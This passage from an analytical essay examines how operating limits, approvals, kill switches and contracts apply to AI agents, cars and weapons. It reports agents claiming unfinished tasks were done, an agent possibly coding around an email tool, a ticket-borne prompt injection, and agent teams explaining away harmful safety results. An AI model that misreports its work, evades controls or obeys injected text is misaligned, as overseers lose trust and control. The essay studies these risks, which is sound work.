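When a provider cannot define the situation, it can still restrict what the system is able to do. But restricting single actions is not enough. If the refund agent issues three refunds of 80 euros on the same order, each passes the 200-euro check, although together they come to 240 euros. To enforce the limit as the shop meant it, the software has to add up earlier refunds on that order.

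An AI agent may have permission to read a company database and to send email, but an external email sent after it has read confidential data could be a leak. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds a general theory on cases like this. It defines a policy as a function of four inputs: which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and the state of the organisation. The function returns the probability that the next step would break a rule, which the software can use to allow or block that step.

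They compare this with the usual methods. A written instruction never to email customer data makes a leak less likely, but it cannot block the email. Access permissions can block it, but they normally allow or forbid an action regardless of what the agent did before. A content filter may detect a social security number in the email, but not that the agent opened a restricted database ten steps earlier.

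In one scenario, an attacker hides instructions in a support ticket, and a customer service agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions and discloses account data. Reading tickets and answering customers are part of the agent's job. The company could add a rule that, once the agent has read a message from outside, it may send account details only to the address already registered for that account. Applying this rule doesn't require judging whether the ticket is suspicious.

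The office assistant described at the beginning could work under similar rules. It might draft as many letters as it liked, pay only existing suppliers, and send nothing outside the company after opening a payroll file. None of these rules depends on what its user meant by "sort out my supplier contracts". Engineers who run computer networks are moving towards similar rules. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats four things as safeguards in their own right, alongside the model's abilities: interfaces that accept only set types of command, fixed budgets, independent checks, and the ability to undo changes.

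Such rules limit the damage a system can do, so they can partly replace limits on where people use it. But an action can follow the rules without being sensible. The assistant could cancel three useful contracts without breaking any of the rules above. Some legitimate work also requires the forbidden sequence, such as when a finance team emails confidential figures to its auditor. The company then has to write an exception, which again requires describing the situations it covers.

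Kaptein and colleagues also warn that restrictions can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. For example, an agent that can write code might bypass the company-controlled email tool by writing its own function for sending email. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, so it has no figures for how many harmful sequences such policies would stop or how much useful work they would block.

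Limits on a model's actions add almost no protection when the model is an assistant without tools. If it tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm comes from the text, and the assistant takes no further action that a rule could stop.

### Can people guess where a model is reliable?

In practice, users set many of the limits themselves by giving a model the tasks they expect it to do well and doing the rest themselves. That would be a reasonable substitute for a written ODD if people could tell which tasks a model does well.

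*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test had 136 families of four questions, each with a first version and three close variants that needed the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When passing a family required four correct answers to each of its four questions, those models passed an average of 86% of families.

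A single wrong answer lowers the stricter score sharply. If a model gives c correct answers out of six to a question, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct answers, this is 5/15, or one third. The researchers multiply the results for the four questions in a family, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 33% on that family.

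The pattern of errors matters more for operating limits than the overall score. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. If the mistakes had clustered on particular kinds of question, a provider could have excluded those kinds.

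A model that failed one question in a family of four was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, compared with an expected 77.4% if failures on the four questions had been unrelated. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but nearly every model could answer the other three. A rule that permits "simple spatial questions" would allow the variant that most models failed, and a rule that forbids them would also exclude the three that nearly all models can answer.

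People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%, and most accurate on pictures, at 84%. The models scored 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on pictures. People and models answered different sets of questions, so only the order can be compared, and it is reversed. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Logical deduction was the hardest kind for people, but models almost always solved it. Ryan and McDermid had warned of such a mismatch, writing that fog or rain need not cause a network the same trouble it causes a driver.

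This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured how well people answered the questions, not how well they could predict where a model would fail. Someone who uses a model every day may learn its weak points. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% does not show how often models fail in everyday use.

The results support one broad limit, on inputs that include pictures. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with pictures. The shop could reasonably send every claim that includes a photograph of damaged goods to an employee, and its software can detect an attachment without error.

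The results also show that an operating limit has to specify settings such as reasoning effort, not only the type of request. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-following families at high reasoning effort but 55.1% at low effort. A company that tests the model at high effort and then lowers it to save money is operating outside the conditions it tested, even if its customers and their questions stay the same.

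### Does a narrow product restore the boundary?

Khlaaf, like Bloomfield and Rushby, wants developers to choose one use, identify its hazards and build protections against them. On this view, people can again set usable operating limits when a general-purpose model is put into a narrow product.

Relins and Birks argue that a police tool built on a general-purpose model stays general-purpose however narrow its task looks, because the category must follow "the model, not the wrapper". They apply this even when the model performs only one step in a chain of software, such as extracting fields from a report. A summary tool, for example, might describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed". A single-button interface does not remove that tendency, which may be hard to detect in thousands of pages of prose. They also expect findings from one deployment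 to carry over poorly to the next, so they would have every organisation produce its own evidence.

In the refund agent example, each side seems right about a different part of the product. The 200-euro cap holds whichever model the shop uses. But the cap wouldn't stop the model from being more suspicious of customers who make spelling mistakes.

Relins and Birks go too far when they treat the properties of one step as properties of the whole system. Suppose the model extracts an order number from a customer's message, and ordinary software then checks that the number belongs to that customer's account. A misread number will almost always fail the check, so the error goes no further. The model may also extract the customer's reason for wanting a refund, which no database can confirm. Stopping errors therefore depends on whether a sound check follows the step, and a single product can include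 steps with and without one.

Bloomfield and Rushby put little trust in the model and rely on checks outside it, which they fear developers will drop as models improve. They don't claim that a narrow product makes its model dependable. The two sides might agree on much of the design of a refund agent, but Relins and Birks would first ask whether the shop needs the model at all, because they prefer a narrow tool wherever one will do. A web form with a menu of reasons could handle many refunds.

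The remaining disagreement is about facts, and a trial could test much of it. Two shops could run the same agent under the same rules. Experienced employees would judge a random sample of each shop's cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and researchers would compare error rates for different groups of customers. If a narrow task restores the boundary, one shop's results should predict the other's after adjusting for their different mixes of claims. If Relins and Birks are right, the results should differ in ways that the mix does not explain. The researchers could also run a purpose-built classifier on the same cases for comparison, since it would probably lose some accuracy between shops too.

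They should then install a new version of the model and repeat the measurements, because a boundary that moves with every update is of limited use. They could also submit each claim in four wordings, using Kelly and colleagues' method. If the agent grants a refund for one wording and refuses it for another, its decision depends on something that the shop's written limits leave out. Relins and Birks propose pausing police use until there are evaluation methods and findings specific to policing, which they call an achievable standard. They do not say what error rate they would accept.

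Rare failures are harder to address. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety researcher Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail seriously about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all of the first system's faults and can repair them, but they will have seen only about 1% of the second's.

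A narrow product keeps out most strange requests, so it might make a model behave more like the system with 100 faults. Engineers could check by counting how many serious failures are of a new kind. If that number falls as experience grows, the limits are working. If nearly every failure is still new after years of use, the product still has the model's long list of rare faults. At one serious failure per million uses, a shop with 100,000 claims a year would wait about ten years for its first, so the shops would have to pool their records.

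## Approving, interrupting and stopping AI agents

Where software can't enforce a limit, the rules for cars and weapons rely on a person. A driver takes over, an operator authorises the attack, or somebody switches the machine off. The user of an AI agent may have to do all three jobs, and the agent may work much faster than the user can read.

### Taking over

A driver who takes back the wheel mainly needs to know where the other vehicles are now, and can see that by looking at the road. What the car did ten minutes ago hardly matters. But a user who takes over from the office assistant halfway through the supplier contracts has to find out which letters it sent, which contracts it read, and why it classified one supplier as no longer in use.

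Gaube and colleagues say one way oversight can reduce harm is by handing control to a person, provided that the person knows enough about the situation to take over safely. This knowledge is hard to get when the system is an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a dense stream of plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages, spread across components that can change or disappear. The user may be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent changed its plan.

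The agent's own account may also be wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. The work may also contain unmarked damage. According to IT Pro's *'LLMs are unreliable delegates'*, Microsoft researchers found that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long workflows. Newer models have since replaced those two, so the figure may now be lower. But a user who takes over a corrupted document still has to find the damage before continuing.

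A level 3 car also alerts the driver to take over, because it can detect that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). An agent can stop and ask a question, but nothing reliably indicates that its task has become unfamiliar. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It also proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A sale below cost is still a valid sale, so it would not have triggered an error message to alert a supervisor.

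Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second agent as chief executive. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The job description was the same in both places but the customers were different, so an ODD for a shopkeeping agent would have had to mention the customers.

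Users look for indirect signs that an agent has gone wrong. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about the coding agents they use. Some suspected trouble when a run took unusually long or the conversation had gone through many turns. One had noticed that after 30 to 60 minutes the agent began to do things nobody had asked for. Another had stopped trying to correct an agent in the middle of a run because it didn't get back on track, and now stops the agent, rewrites the instructions and starts again.

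Starting again is a good fallback for code, because a developer can throw away the failed attempt, but it doesn't work for letters that suppliers have already received.

### Approving every action

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour, and its user needs 15 seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take 400 × 15 = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes, for every hour the agent works.

If the agent doesn't wait for approval, the user falls 40 minutes further behind on reviewing its actions every hour. After an eight-hour day, the user still has more than five hours of reading left, all about things the agent has already done. If the agent does wait, an hour of its work takes two hours and forty minutes, and the user spends 100 of those minutes approving. If the user could have done the job faster by hand, delegating it wastes time. To keep up with the agent at full speed, the user would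 have to make a decision every nine seconds and do nothing else.

Fifteen seconds is enough to check that an agent is allowed to open a file, but too short to judge a letter that ends a contract. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for a single decision, and that wasn't enough time to correct wrong information.

Two reviewers could share the work, each spending 50 minutes of every hour on it. But each would see only half the actions, and some dangers arise from a sequence of actions. The person who approves an email to an outside address may not know that a colleague approved opening the payroll file.

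Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users review an agent's actions in batches. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, so the user can judge related actions side by side. If the 400 actions form 20 batches and each takes two minutes to review, the user spends 40 minutes instead of 100. This suits an agent that edits a copy of a document, but an agent that sends letters would have to hold back every letter in a batch until the user had seen the batch.

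### What users do in practice

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of them if 93% were harmless. Judging how carefully users review requests would require knowing how many of the approved actions were mistakes.

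Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is the work that follows one message from the user. So people seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, much as a driver does at level 2. That may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't measure how often users should have stepped in. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

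The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give a less reassuring picture of the watching. The developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and those who looked at its log mostly skimmed it. Nearly all their checking came afterwards, and they relied on shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
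- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Trusting an agent's work on an unfamiliar subject is risky because the reviewer is less able to catch mistakes. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to him a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

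The developers put more effort into oversight when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on an exact account of what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for a demonstration, which is reasonable as long as the prototypes are not later put to real use.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed only seventeen developers, in July and August 2025, and twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews relied on self-reported habits, and the researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The developers also tended to give their agents small tasks, which makes a quick glance more defensible. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so a quick glance covers less of the work. The researchers expect less experienced users to have more trouble than these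 developers did.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use. Their position paper reviews existing research and reports no experiment. It starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent quite a while on a very small change, something like a font size, because an agent had written the code.

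The paper also describes a danger that driving doesn't have in the same form. Developers can use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of a model. Tired users tend to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce more of these plans, which are harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. A company could look for early signs by tracking how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as the work gets more complex, reviewers are probably paying less attention. The paper acknowledges that managers could also use these records to monitor employees for other purposes.

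### Stopping

Gardhouse and colleagues examine two ways to stop an agent that has gone wrong. A kill switch shuts the system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to specify those events in advance. That will often be impossible when an agent works in new situations. A rollback returns the system to an earlier state, so it requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist if the agent has taken irreversible actions.

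Their point about kill switches is strong for automatic triggers, but a person can press stop because something looks odd, even if nobody had anticipated it. Some automatic triggers also work without anyone predicting the particular failure. A cap on the day's total losses would have halted the office shop whether it was selling metal cubes or giving away consoles. But a person has to be watching to notice anything odd, and a cap takes effect only once the losses are large enough.

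The safe-state problem is harder. A car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on is visible to other drivers, and the danger it poses doesn't depend on why its owner was travelling.

Suppose the office assistant is paying 60 suppliers, and its user presses stop during the 35th payment. The last 25 suppliers have not been paid, and some may charge late fees. The bank may also have accepted the 35th payment before the assistant recorded it. The company's books would then list only 34 payments, and anyone who resumed from them would pay the 35th supplier twice.

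Engineers can make this safer by giving each payment a unique number and having the payment software reject a number it has already processed. They can also let the assistant stop only between payments, and have ordinary software print a list of who has been paid. Programmers are better off still, because they routinely keep earlier versions of their code and can restore one within seconds.

A safe state for a payment run is possible, but someone has to design it for payment runs. Cancelling contracts and booking travel for 30 people each need a different one. Carmakers solved this problem for a single task, driving. Users can give a general-purpose agent a new task every day, and nobody will have worked out how to stop that task safely halfway through.

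### Levels of autonomy without operating conditions

Several researchers have proposed autonomy scales for agents that resemble the driving levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which Kevin Feng and colleagues published in 2025, defines five levels by the role left for the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
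| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only when the agent is blocked or an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can use an emergency stop |

The scale keeps the most useful feature of the driving levels, a clear division of work between person and machine. It also separates autonomy, which the developer chooses, from the model's capability. A company can run a very capable model at level 1, just as a carmaker can require a driver's full attention in a car that might manage without it.

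The scale lacks an operational design domain (ODD). At level 4, the user approves risky actions, but the scale doesn't specify the tasks or conditions in which this has been shown to work. The shop's refund agent could be at level 5 for refunds up to 200 euros and at level 4 above that, while the same model in the office assistant might belong at level 2 for anything involving a contract. Without an ODD, a company could test an agent on filing documents, call it level 4, and sell it to people who use it to negotiate.

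The two scales also treat fallback in opposite ways. From level 4 upwards, a car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the manufacturer takes over a duty that the driver has at lower levels. At the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an observer who is less involved than users at any lower level but still controls the emergency stop. That level doesn't require the agent to bring its work to a safe condition.

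Mitchell and colleagues object that descriptions of this kind leave out how demanding each role is. To approve an agent's decisions well, a person has to judge each one as an expert in the task, while remembering the plan and what the agent has already done, even though an approver sounds less busy than a collaborator.

### Deciding the limits before the run

Baum and colleagues would have the user do much of the work of oversight before and after the agent's run, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. The user first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to the user. The agent works within the agenda, and the user then inspects the results and revises the agenda for the next run. The user can still intervene during the run,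 on terms the agenda sets.

This is close to what a commander does before launching a drone. Baum and colleagues build on the same idea of tracking that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed for weapons. They also adopt a distinction between near and distant reasons that Santoni de Sio later drew with Giulio Mecacci. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car that responds well to every reason to brake or merge, but not to the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

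Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group, who considers supervising students one of her main duties. The agent declines meetings, always for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them. Suppose that in one week the agent declines 8 of 10 requests from students and 6 of 30 from everyone else. Someone who approved each refusal would have seen 14 reasonable decisions. The problem is visible only in the refusal rates, which are 80% for students and 20% for everyone else.

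Software could count refusals and alert her, but only if she had thought to count students separately. Otherwise she finds out at the inspection, after the students have gone a week without supervision. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda is complete. They expect the agenda to improve with each round, as inspection reveals expectations the user never wrote down.

That is plausible for a mail agent, because next week's mail will resemble this week's. It is much less plausible when a user has the agent sort contracts on Monday and plan a conference on Tuesday, because what the user learns from inspecting Monday's run may not apply to Tuesday's. Anticipatory oversight therefore also needs a fairly stable task, though some details can vary.

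People may also not bother to write the agenda. All the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed saw a need to constrain their agents. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, but one used the default mode and had not "messed around with the configurations too much". Others doubted that they had much control over the agent. If experienced developers leave the settings alone, many office workers will too, and the provider's defaults will serve as their agenda.

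Baum and colleagues hold that the user must answer for any harm that occurs, even if the user was not at fault, because the user had the chance to take precautions. They mean that the user must explain and justify the agenda, which is different from deserving blame. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it is fair only if the user could shape what the agent did. Their account is philosophical, and they leave open whether current technology can support it. Where it can't, they would postpone using agents for high-risk work.

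### Asking only before irreversible acts

A user who can't approve 400 actions an hour may be able to approve the few that matter most. In what Mitchell and colleagues call action gating, the agent needs explicit approval before it takes a consequential step and works freely otherwise.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save users a lot of time. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 400 actions an hour would need approval about three times. Even at three minutes per request, the user would spend about ten minutes on approvals instead of 100. The share varies with the work, and an assistant that mainly sends letters would need approval far more often. The estimate is also uncertain because an AI model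 classified the actions and couldn't always determine their consequences.

The weak point of this method is classifying actions as reversible or irreversible, because the answer depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until 6 p.m. and cost the full price a minute later. If a model decides which actions need approval and wrongly classifies one as reversible, the user never gets a request to approve it.

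Approval requests arrive without their context. If the agent asks three times an hour, it has taken well over a hundred actions since the user last looked, and the user has to reconstruct enough of them to judge the next one. Drivers face a larger version of this problem when they take over from an automated car. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the request should offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation, or ask the user which assumption the approval rests on. Both approaches deliberately slow users down, and early evidence suggests that users dislike such systems.

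Gating also misses harm that builds up from small steps. The head of the research group could have reversed any one of those meeting refusals with a short email, so none of them would have needed her approval.

### Naming who is responsible in a team of agents

When several agents share a job, a user who watches one of them sees only part of the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether agents in a team look after safety as well as a single agent does. In one experiment, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less.

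No software could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the $100,000 budget covered at most 14 treatments, with the other 86 patients discharged. Even perfect software would miss half of the sepsis cases if it kept to the budget. The agents had to choose between the goals, and the researchers compared the choices of one agent with those of a team of a manager and eight programmers.

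A good result from a single agent did not guarantee a good result from a team built on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 points with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished system for safety. When they found a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most effective approach was to have the manager write a safety specification for the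 entire system and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change any file. With both measures in place, the team was about as cautious as a single agent.

The result supports an old lesson from human organisations that when everyone shares a duty, nobody may perform it. But the safety lead was an AI agent, which can't pay damages or explain itself to a patient's family, so it isn't the responsible party that the rules for cars and weapons require. Because it has the authority to change any file, it could also damage all of them. The researchers tested only Claude models and used a single agent's choices as the standard, which a doctor might not accept.

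A company that uses such a team still needs a person with the authority to stop the team, and that person has to be able to stop every agent. In the software that Srinivasan and colleagues built for their experiments, agents run at the same time, and an idle agent becomes active when it receives a message. Stopping only the manager agent would leave the programmer agents working on tasks it had already assigned.

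### Failing the task

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that sets rules for its AI models themselves. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Its overriding objective is that people keep "meaningful control" over AI, a phrase also used in the weapons debate. The trade publication THE Journal reported that the draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

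Under a rule like this, if the hospital in the sepsis experiment had stated both goals as firm limits, the model would have had to report that it couldn't meet them together. A person would then have decided how many missed cases to accept to stay within budget. That is a better use of human judgement than approving 400 small steps, because the hospital itself should make the choice between money and lives.

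Nobody knows yet how well models would follow the rule. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft is not yet training its models on the draft. The company planned to revise the text after a public consultation and use it for models from 2027. Training would make models more likely to follow the rule but, unlike a payment cap enforced outside the model, would not guarantee it.

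The rule also depends on someone having stated the limits, and a user who types "sort out my supplier contracts" has stated none. If tight limits often cause an agent to fail tasks, its user will be tempted to loosen them.

The timing of a failure also matters. Suppose the 60 suppliers are owed 52,000 euros in total and the assistant may spend 40,000. If it adds up the invoices first and declines to start, nobody is worse off, and the user can raise the limit or choose whom to pay. If it discovers at the 47th payment that it would exceed the limit, it will have obeyed the rule but left 14 suppliers unpaid, and the order of the invoices will have decided which ones.

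## General-purpose models inside weapons systems and cars

Engineers and armed forces have begun to use general-purpose models in driving and warfare, where the task can stay fixed even if the software changes. If oversight works because the task is fixed, the rules for driving and weapons should still work when one component is a general-purpose model. They work quite well when the model steers a car, less well when it is part of a weapon and picks the targets, and hardly at all when it advises the people who choose the targets.

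### Advice before the weapon

American forces began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) cites reports that the American and Israeli militaries used OpenAI's GPT-4 to process intelligence. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed during the 2026 conflict with Iran that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could include much besides language models.

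Much military staff work is reading and writing, which suits general-purpose models. An officer can ask one to summarize the night's reports, draft plans for moving a convoy, or list possible targets. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, imagines an intelligence analyst who has to name ten priority targets in an area and asks an AI platform for them, as a visitor to a city might ask for restaurants.

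Suppose the model reads 4,000 reports and proposes ten targets, and the commander approves eight. A person has authorised every strike, but the model selected the ten places the commander considered and determined whether the information on each house included a family moving in last week.

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps. The commander sets objectives, the staff develops targets and then matches them with weapons or other means, the commander decides, forces carry out the decision, and the staff assesses the result. The list of ten comes from the second step, before any weapon is involved. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

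DiNapoli illustrates the gap with three programs the US Army tested in 2020. One combined data from many sensors, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and the third paired targets with weapons. Together they covered much of the work that leads up to an attack, but the directive didn't apply to them because none was a weapon. Many such tools also escape the legal reviews that states hold for new weapons. DiNapoli doesn't describe these programs as language models, so the gap isn't specific to such models. A general-purpose model widens the gap, because an analyst can turn a summarising tool into a targeting tool by typing a different question.

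### Control before, during and after

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to stop asking whether a human is "in the loop". The answer depends on where someone draws the loop, and a person counts as in it even when they aren't paying attention. The phrase also shifts focus away from designers. After the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

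He would replace the concept of the loop with meaningful human control over the development, selection and engagement of targets, whether or not the system is a weapon. He defines control as generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control at one stage requires more at another. Unlike Article 36, he doesn't require that somebody be able to intervene during the attack.

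DiNapoli's example of control by design is a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Even in automatic mode, its targeting reflects the judgement of engineers who studied what those threats look like. This works because the engineers knew what the gun would have to recognise. The developers of a language model don't know whether an analyst will ask it for a weather summary or a list of ten targets, so under DiNapoli's rule, operators and supervisors have to supply more of the control.

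He accepts part of this in a footnote, where he says that if the developers don't understand how the platform produces its list, the analyst's carefully worded prompt gives only an illusion of control. Elsewhere he allows that extensive testing can provide that understanding, as Kepler understood the motion of the planets decades before Newton explained it. But the planets' orbits stayed the same while Kepler studied them, whereas the analyst's question and the reports change from week to week. The department could make testing more informative by keeping the kind of list, the permitted sources and the form of the answer the same.

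Critics object that human control is an illusion when a machine reads far more than any person can. DiNapoli replies that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. But a conductor can hear a wrong note, whereas a commander given ten proposals by a model can't tell from them that it left out a report.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, also blames the vocabulary, but he objects to the word "meaningful". DiNapoli thinks the word's openness is a strength, and compares it to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. Holland Michel thinks it has helped to stall the UN talks for a dozen years and hides an important risk, which is that an army can have a responsible chain of command and a kill switch while the person in charge never thinks about the decision. He proposes "mindful" human control for all military AI, which requires a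 user who is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases and fatigue.

Holland Michel's most practical suggestion is an interface that makes the user confirm through other sources that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack. This check could reveal the family in the house, provided the other sources don't draw on the same reports. Mindfulness is harder to establish. Holland Michel suggests that investigators judge a user against a reasonable standard of it, but the Patriot crew in 2003 could have met such a standard and still shot down the Tornado, because their information was wrong.

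### Are a commander's existing duties enough?

The United States has consistently rejected a "human control" standard. In its 2024 submission to the UN, which DiNapoli quotes, it said the key issue is ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Supporters of this position can point out that the law of armed conflict already binds whoever orders a strike, whether the information came from an informer, a satellite photograph or a language model. They can add that staff officers who give advice don't undergo weapons reviews.

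This is persuasive as a statement of the law, and a separate rule for every source of advice would be unworkable. DiNapoli's counterexample is a drone that is programmed to obey the law and follows enemy fighters through a city. It fires in a fairly quiet street and kills several civilians, although the next block would have been empty. He considers the strike lawful and asks whether a human would have waited. But if waiting had no downside, the duty to take feasible precautions arguably required it, so the example may show a badly programmed drone more than a gap in the law.

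A better practical objection is that a commander learns over time how far to trust a particular analyst and can question that analyst about a doubtful report, while according to Boulanin, there were no formal methods for evaluating the reliability of generative AI. The existing duties make the commander answerable for the strike, but they don't specify how many of the 4,000 reports someone must read before relying on the list.

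### A general-purpose model in the drone

Boulanin, who studies military AI, says generative models inside a weapon could interpret a scene, turn spoken orders into a plan, and revise the plan when circumstances change. Scene interpretation might help protect people, because a model that relates objects and people to one another could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. But it could miss a surrender if its training data covered the soldier's language or culture poorly.

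Suppose the drone over the coast carries such a model, and the commander says, "Destroy any radar that threatens the convoy, and stay away from the harbour." Ordinary software can still enforce the limits on time, area and number of attacks. The model can turn "the harbour" into an area on a map, which the commander can check before launch. "Threatens" is more difficult, because the model has to judge which radars threaten the convoy, and testers have no complete list of the situations in which it will make that judgment. The earlier target profile was a particular radar signal, which testers could reproduce.

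Boulanin concludes that generative AI mostly worsens known risks and creates few that are fundamentally new. Most of the measures discussed at the UN, including testing and limits on each operation, therefore remain relevant. This argument is convincing for limits that work outside the model but less so for testing, since he also says that tests cannot cover every situation a weapon may meet.

In April 2025 he thought militaries were unlikely to put generative AI into weapons in the near term, because it fell short of their standards for critical software. Models have improved greatly since then. He also named pressures toward adoption, including rivalry between states and AI companies' need for revenue.

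### A boundary in a supplier's contract

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, concerned limits set by a contract, not a weapons rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

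In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, much as a carmaker might say that a feature isn't ready for snow. He defended the surveillance restriction on different grounds, arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

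Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the military needed access for every lawful purpose and that a supplier must not hold "veto power" over its operations. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

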